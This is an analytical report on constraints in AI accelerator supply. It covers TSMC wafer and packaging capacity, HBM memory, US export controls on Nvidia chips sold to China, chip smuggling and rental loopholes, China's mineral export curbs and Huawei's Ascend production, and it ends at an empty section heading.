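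Samsung has repeatedly warned investors that consumer demand is weak, but the shortage has been very profitable for it. In October it forecast third-quarter operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Profits on this scale can pay for new factories, but memory makers, too, need to build cleanrooms first.

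Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that he expects HBM to remain one of the main constraints for the rest of the decade. He forecasts a market of more than $100 billion by 2030. Growth from $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion would be only 23% a year. The market almost doubled in 2025, so this forecast looks low. If it is right, and prices per gigabyte don't fall sharply, memory would keep sales of computing power from growing at close to 2.5× a year.

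### How much supply can grow in 2027 and 2028

The next table shows estimates of how much the supply of each component to accelerator designers could grow each year. It also shows how much more computing power they would need from each wafer or gigabyte for sales to keep growing 2.5× a year.

| Component | Supply growth in 2027 | Improvement needed for 2.5× | Supply growth in 2028 | Improvement needed for 2.5× |
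|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 1.5–1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.8–2.1× | 1.2–1.4× | 1.5–1.7× | 1.4–1.7× |
| HBM | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.8× |

The packaging figures assume that TSMC expands its capacity by 60% each year. TrendForce reports a plan to expand by more than 60% by 2027, but the rate for 2028 is a guess. Outside suppliers would add to these figures.

The table's logic estimates are based on N3 output growing 25% to 50% a year and AI's share of that output rising to 86% in 2027 and 100% in 2028. An analyst on TSMC's July call said the company had earlier projected growth of 25% a year for N3 and 5-nanometre capacity combined, and Wei replied that the figure was now bigger. The 2027 estimate is somewhat high because some of the new N3 wafers will replace 5-nanometre wafers that AI chips use today. The 2028 estimate leaves out accelerators made on N2,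 which could add a lot.

The HBM figures are the least certain. They depend on the assumptions that HBM takes 25% of DRAM wafers in 2026, 35% in 2027 and 45% in 2028, and that total DRAM capacity grows 10% a year. If HBM4 also needs more wafer capacity per gigabit, supply will grow more slowly.

If computing power per unit of chip area improves 1.35× a year, as Dean assumes, N3 supply could support growth of about 2.5× in 2027, mostly because phone makers would give up their wafers. CoWoS packaging would support about 2.1×, so designers would need help from Intel, ASE and Amkor. HBM could support 2.5× if Rubin needs half as much memory per H100e.

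The outlook for 2028 is weaker. With the same 1.35× improvement per wafer or gigabyte, packaging would support growth of about 2.2×, N3 wafers 2.0× to 2.3×, and memory 1.9×. Accelerators on N2 could lift the limit on logic, but they would also need packaging and memory. Known plans therefore support sales growth of around 2× better than 2.5×, even before EUV machines become scarce.

### Dependence on TSMC

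TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and nearly all CoWoS packages. A mistake in its planning therefore affects almost every accelerator designer at once, as the N3 shortage did.

Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, so an earthquake, blockade or war there could stop much of the world's accelerator production. Disruptions elsewhere can also threaten production. In April 2026, after trouble in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May, about six weeks ahead. TSMC expected no near-term disruption to its operations.

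If production stopped, accelerator sales would fall within a few months as designers used up the wafers and packages already in progress. The chips in data centres would keep working, but the world's computing power would stop growing. Any further growth in training runs would then come largely at the expense of other uses.

New factories abroad will reduce the risk slowly. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but it hasn't published a schedule for the latest $100 billion. Of the nearly 20 factories it is building, 13 are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad. It also prioritizes its newest process when allocating land in Taiwan, because engineers there need to work closely with the research teams.

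Samsung and Intel can't quickly replace TSMC. Designers usually choose a manufacturer one to three years before production, and Wei says that adopting a new partner's technology and reaching high volume takes about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but a designer would at least have to adapt its chip to the new manufacturer's process. Tesla has done this in advance by preparing its AI5 and AI6 chips for both Samsung and TSMC.

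## What export controls have done to accelerator supply

US export controls have changed who can buy leading accelerators much more than they have changed how many exist. The developers with the largest known training runs are American, so refusing a chip to a Chinese company does not reduce their supply, and may increase it if the seller offers them the chip instead. Controls lower the world's largest possible run only if they reduce supply outside China. They could do this by leading Nvidia to use scarce components in deliberately slow chips, or by provoking China to withhold materials that chipmakers need.

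### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. It measures chips mainly by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
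|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

BIS announced its first accelerator rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second to make the A800, which it could sell to China without a licence. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800.

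These chips kept their full peak speed but had slower links between them, which reduces utilisation when many chips train one model. Engineers can recover some of the loss with careful programming. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap with a rule announced on 17 October 2023, which dropped the condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. To stop companies from buying many small chips instead, BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. The lowest limits covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

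Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Its TPP is about 2,370, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, so it is poor for training and fairly good for inference.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies. Most other countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s each. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19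 November 2026.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Three months later, the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

Trump went further in December 2025 and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026, when it began to review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. This includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

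Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions on H200 sales to China. Sales couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers or reduce the production capacity available to them. The chips also had to pass through the US, where they were independently tested and incurred a 25% tariff.

### Nvidia's sales to China

| Nvidia's fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of total revenue |
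|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell after the first two rules, but the company's revenue there still tripled because demand for AI chips was growing quickly and Nvidia kept finding products it could sell. These figures include graphics chips for games, so they overstate sales of accelerators.

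The April 2025 decision to require licences for H20 exports had a more abrupt effect. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. In the following quarter it sold no H20s to customers in China.

Permission to resume H20 sales made little difference because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

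The H200 met the same resistance. The US approved more buyers in 2026, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first significant shipments reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

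By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. At Epoch AI's H100 prices, that would buy 80,000 to 109,000 chips, far fewer than the number in Hong Kong. Nvidia must therefore have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips in other quarters, sold them through other companies or not yet counted them as sales.

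On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. It didn't explain why.

Whether a Chinese developer gets 10,000 chips or 100,000 greatly affects how large a training run it can do, but has very little effect on the world's supply. A 90-day run at 40% utilisation would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H200s, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4, and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000, more than half of what was used for Grok 4. If the ten approved companies had each received 100,000 H200s, they would have taken about 3% of the computing power sold in 2026.

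### Smuggled chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used public evidence such as press reports of individual deals, which is incomplete because smugglers don't report their sales. If the chips were all H100s or H200s, the median would be less than 3% of the computing power sold worldwide that year. But a single developer with all 140,000 could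 nearly have matched Grok 4's training compute in 90 days.

Trade statistics offer another way to detect diverted chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips in the mid-2020s, higher than the size of their economies would suggest. An analyst can compare a country's imports with the number of chips its data centres could hold and power. A large surplus of imports would suggest that some chips went elsewhere.

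Errors in either figure can distort the comparison. Customs categories mix accelerators with other computers, some imported servers pass through a country legally, and data centres rarely publish how many chips they contain. A surplus also does not show where the missing chips went. Malaysia's records may improve. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

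The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that the company helped provide restricted chips to China. On 23 November, the US government added Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to its trade blacklist, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*.

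Smuggling weakens the controls but does not change world supply, because Nvidia has already made and sold the smuggled chips. They provide about as much computing power in China as they would have in Malaysia.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting computing time over the internet. The October 2023 rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to such a company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user.

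The rule of November 2026 ends most remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit.

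This is a low threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than an eighth of GPT-4's training compute and about 0.5% of Grok 4's. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 would be almost three times the threshold. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and run experiments on them, but couldn't easily combine them for one large run.

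Data centres that already provided more than this must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. Strict enforcement could cut off a major source of computing power for Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media don't need a licence. This is a possible loophole because the same chips can train a language model.

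BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Lawyers at several firms doubt this, but the claim gives data-centre owners a reason to drop large Chinese customers without waiting for a licence decision.

To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are going to US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved. Another provision makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get foreign factories such as TSMC's to make their designs.

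### Pending bills

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker needed to approve the addition did so on 3 December. None of the three bills had become law by then.

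- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
- The Chip Security Act would require some chips to carry location trackers.
- The Match Act would further restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

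The ban on Blackwell sales to China would limit the president's freedom to allow them later, but it would not immediately reduce China's supply, because the administration has never allowed them. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, so an 18-month ban might expire before he wanted to allow the sales.

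Location trackers would probably have more effect on the current flow of chips. They would help investigators find smuggled chips, but only new ones, and a smuggler who could disable the tracker or fake its location would avoid detection.

### Whether barred chips go to other buyers

Blocking a chip sale to China doesn't change the supply of wafers, memory and packaging. While these are scarce, Nvidia should be able to sell the same chip, or another made from the same components, to someone else.

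The October 2023 rule is a good test because packaging was limiting output at the time. China and other affected countries had accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter after the rule, China's share dropped to around 5%, but total data-centre revenue rose from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion. Sales outside the affected countries must have grown from about $11 billion to about $17 billion in three months. Without the rule, other customers could have bought almost as much only if Nvidia had made more chips, which the packaging shortage prevented.

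The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10% to 14% of data-centre revenue at the current annual rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for chips. She had a reason to reassure investors, but the shortages of wafers, memory and packaging support her claim.

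Export controls give American developers a modest benefit. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 10% of the world's accelerators, directly or through overseas data centres, and all of these went to other buyers instead. Those buyers would then have 11% more accelerators (1 ÷ 0.9). If chip sales grow 2.5× a year, the same buyers would have reached that level about six weeks later without the controls.

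Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could move to new customers even faster, because they are already installed and have power. A data centre in Malaysia that loses a Chinese customer can rent the same machines to an American developer. Their distance from the US makes them hard to include in a training run there, but the developer could use them to serve users or run experiments, which would free chips elsewhere for training.

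### When other buyers can't replace China

A chip designed for one market is hard to sell in another. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its unsold H20s, which were designed for China, because it expected to recover little from them. It later sold about $650 million of these weaker chips to a customer outside China during the shortage, but most of the stock remained unsold.

Making H20s also reduced the total supply of computing power, a larger loss, which that charge doesn't include. Nvidia makes the H20 from the same kind of die as the H100, with much of the circuitry disabled, so each H20 uses about as much silicon, packaging and memory as an H100. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in early 2025, or about 380,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each. Together they had only as much computing power as 57,000 H100s. The same parts could have made about 380,000 H100s, and the difference equals about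 12% of all the computing power sold worldwide that quarter.

This is an upper estimate because some of those dies probably had defects that made them unusable as H100s, and the H20's older type of memory may not have been scarce. But the H20 is the clearest case where export controls may have reduced world supply. The A800 and H800 did not reduce supply this way because they kept their full speed, and neither did the H200s sold in 2026.

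Finished chips can also go unused. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong stay in storage, the world loses the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, or about 2% of the computing power sold in 2026. Their memory would have been enough for about 290,000 B300s, which together would have had slightly more computing power. Washington had approved the sales and Beijing held up the imports, so US rules aren't the direct cause. But a chip is more likely to sit idle if its buyer needs permission from two rival governments than if it is sold within the US.

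Redirected chips also need powered data centres, which take longer to build than chips take to ship. If developers in the US run short of these, accelerators that would have gone to finished sites in Malaysia will have to wait. The exception for US-based companies reduces this problem, because an American cloud company can still send chips to its own sites in Malaysia.

All of this assumes that chips are scarce. If AI spending fell and Nvidia had unsold stock, losing its Chinese customers would reduce its sales and soon its chip production, and suppliers would have less reason to build new factories. At present, TSMC and the memory makers are building less capacity than their customers want, so losing some Chinese demand probably has little effect on their plans.

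The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers priority for accelerators, but Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. Such a law would make little difference during a shortage, since American buyers already outbid most others.

Controls also encourage China to make more accelerators of its own, which adds to the world's total without increasing what American developers can buy.

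### China's controls on materials

China could reduce accelerator supply for everyone by restricting the materials chipmakers use. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium.

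In December 2024, shortly after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the US. It imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and expanded them in October. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, China suspended the ban on minerals and the October measures for a year.

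These suspensions are now short. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the pause in the minerals ban now lasts until 27 January 2027. The pause in the October rare-earth measures ends on 10 January, along with the trade truce. Exporters still need licences during the suspensions, and sales to the US military remain prohibited, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

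The minerals ban would probably do little direct harm to accelerator production. Accelerators' logic dies and memory are made of silicon, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and the ban covers only exports to the US. Gallium and germanium matter more for power electronics and the optical equipment that connects servers, so a shortage could delay data centres.

Rare earths are the greater danger. Chipmaking machines use them in magnets, motors and lasers, for example in the fast-moving stages of a lithography machine. China's October 2025 measures would have applied to some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. They also provided for case-by-case review of rare earths bought to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or the equipment that produces such chips. China could therefore have delayed supplies to TSMC and ASML even though neither is American.

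Stocks of materials would protect factories for a while, and installed machines rarely need new magnets, so ASML's production of new machines would probably suffer before TSMC's production of chips. But if a shortage delayed accelerator production by three months, supply growing 2.5× a year would be about 20% lower at any given date than without the delay. That loss is roughly twice what other buyers would gain if Chinese companies lost a tenth of the world's accelerators.

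China warned of countermeasures after the November 2026 rule but still extended the suspensions. This suggests that it prefers to hold countermeasures in reserve, at least while trade talks continue. Its response to the pending bills and to the expiry of the truce in January will show whether that preference holds.

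## How many accelerators China can make

Chinese developers who can't buy or rent enough foreign accelerators depend on chips made at home, most of which Huawei designs. In 2026 Huawei's chips will account for about 3% of the computing power sold worldwide. The supply of memory limits how many of these chips can be made, and an older manufacturing process limits each chip's speed.

### What the controls restrict

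Export controls stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore uses an older method, immersion lithography. A thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer lets the machine print finer patterns, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

The controls also cover the most advanced immersion machines, but they have gaps. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, point out that China could still buy ASML's NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre chips. US equipment rules also tend to exempt Japanese and Dutch companies, whose governments often add matching controls six months later or not at all. Chinese chipmakers stockpile machines in the meantime.

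Memory controls came later, on 2 December 2024, when BIS announced restrictions on advanced HBM and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time. Chinese companies obtained about 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

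An immersion machine can't print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure, so SMIC splits a layer's pattern across several photomasks. It prints and etches one set of lines, coats the wafer again, aligns the next mask with the existing lines and prints another set between them. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one.

The extra steps also create more chances for defects and alignment errors. If a process adds 100 steps and each one ruins 0.1% of the dies, together they ruin about 10%. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. Engineers therefore wait longer to learn whether a change has improved the yield.

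If defects fall at random across the wafer,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The lower yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the newer Ascend 950. Each chip contains two of these dies. The next table applies the same illustrative defect density to both chips.

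| Chip | Complete dies per wafer | Share that work | Chips per wafer | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 80 | 18% | 7 | 6 |
| 950 | 143 | 35% | 25 | 13 |

The smaller dies roughly double the computing power from each wafer, although each chip is slower. SMIC's actual yields are not public, so the ratio is more useful than the totals. The TSMC wafer in the earlier example yields 41 H100s, which together have three times the computing power of the wafer of 950s.

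SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's N3. Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

Published figures differ partly because some are counts of dies and others are counts of finished chips. A Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans, relayed by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, uses both units. For 2027, Huawei has announced launch dates but no volumes, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

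| Year | Estimate or plan | Unit | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Finished chips, mostly 910Bs | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | Finished chips | US official estimate, 2025 |
| 2025 | About 300,000 | Finished 910Cs only | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025 |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Finished chips, including 653,000 910Cs | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
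| 2025 | 800,000 | Finished chips | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Finished 910Cs, using Chinese HBM only | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
| 2026 | 600,000 | Finished 910Cs only | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025 |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascend chips | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished chips | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 2027 | No volume given | 960DT due in the first quarter, 960PR in the third | The Indian Express, September 2026 |

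The planned 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 two-die chips, far fewer than the estimate of 1.5 million chips. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* adds that Bloomberg's die counts include dies in stock and allow for expected failures.

The fourfold gap for 2025 depends largely on parts that Huawei had obtained earlier. Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by ordering through another company, in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so that could be enough for about 1.4 million chips. Huawei also had a stockpile of HBM. An estimate that counted only what Chinese factories could make in 2025 would miss most of these parts, but it isn't clear whether the US estimate was made that way.

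Estimates of output also depend on the yield assumed for SMIC. Each 910C has two dies, so making 200,000 a year takes 400,000 good dies. At a yield of 18%, SMIC would need about 28,000 wafers a year, or 2,300 a month. That is only 5% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC had at the end of 2025. They conclude that SMIC could easily make more dies than Huawei had memory for, and that the figure of 200,000 was far too low.

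The higher estimates are more convincing because they account for the foreign parts, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. But Bloomberg's sources put 910C output in 2025 at less than half the SemiAnalysis figure, so the true total could be well below 800,000.

### Output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will provide 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. It based the chip count on the memory available for each type of chip.

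| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM | 0.38 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 0.34 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.12 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.04 |

The last column follows from Epoch AI's total and the 950's speed, about half that of an H100. A 910C therefore counts as about 0.79 H100e, more than its successor, the 950, which has smaller dies. If a single-die 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's 2025 output was about 0.58 million H100e on the higher estimate, or 4% of world sales. If world sales reach 32 million H100e in 2026, Huawei's share will fall to about 3%, even though it will make nearly twice as many chips as in 2025.

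Other Chinese designers add a little. Cambricon, the best known, was aiming to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory. If Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic production, as Epoch AI assumes, China's total is about 1.1 million H100e.

Only about 14% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during the year, so Huawei will have to replace the 910Cs in 2027 just to keep its output from falling. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next training chip forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply couldn't keep up with demand. The earlier launch won't help much if there isn't enough memory for the chip.

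### Chinese memory at the end of 2026

No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the closest. It has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's B300, to several Chinese chip designers.

In October 2026, people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the company's advanced AI memory was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output, if each wafer holds the same amount of memory. In testing, the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

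CXMT's willingness to start with such poor yields is a sign of shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50%, partly because of memory costs.

Epoch AI's production estimate looks optimistic in light of these reports. It uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and it assumes that a smaller company, XMC, also supplies Huawei. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 0.76 million H100e.

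Huawei describes its own memory in the 950PR as HBM but doesn't say who makes it. Epoch AI thinks it is a slower kind of memory, because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

CXMT has the money to expand. It made a profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. But its profits come from ordinary DRAM, on which its gross margin was about 85% in the first half of the year. Like its Korean rivals, it gives up profitable sales of ordinary DRAM when it moves wafers to HBM.

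### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). These would not let SMIC print finer lines than ASML's machines do, but they could let it keep expanding if the Match Act or a similar law cut off further imports.

EUV is much further away. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported on Chinese claims of a breakthrough.

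In one visible sign of progress, the startup Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it needs another three to five years to become a commercial product. Langdao appears to measure the power where the light is created, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected and focused the light, which gives a lower figure.

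ASML's history suggests that factory use will take longer. Its early machines had light sources of up to 11 watts in 2012, and it introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. At the same pace, a Chinese source would reach 250 watts around 2032. The machine also needs mirrors, stages and control systems. Epoch AI likewise expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030. China could move faster because it knows the design works.

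### The largest Chinese training runs

DeepSeek is one of the few Chinese developers that publish enough information to calculate the compute of their training runs. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and less than 1% of Grok 4's.

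Huawei reported a larger run in 2025. It trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. The same calculation gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. Chinese developers may well have done larger runs since.

Other developers have found Ascend chips hard to train on. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money wasn't a problem for the company but the ban on advanced chips was.

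Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192 chips and has about 4,100 H100e of computing power. At 40% utilisation, one system could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, four times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Actual utilisation may be lower, because data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested.

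The 2026 supply permits much larger runs, but only if one developer gets a large part of it. The 910Cs and 950DTs, the chips with HBM, total about 0.5 million H100e. A developer with a tenth of them could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is about 30% of Grok 4's total and 6% of what the 5× trend implied for mid-2026. With 100,000 imported H200s, a developer could do a run twice as large.

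The 950PRs might help with pretraining, which does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. They are less suited to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates long answers and reads its parameters from memory for every token.

Huawei seems to be spreading its chips across many customers. It has deployed more than 1,000 linked systems of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, and says it has more than 370 customers for such systems. If each system has 384 chips, the average customer has about 1,000 chips, which is far too few for a frontier training run.

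### Whether the controls hold China back or build a rival

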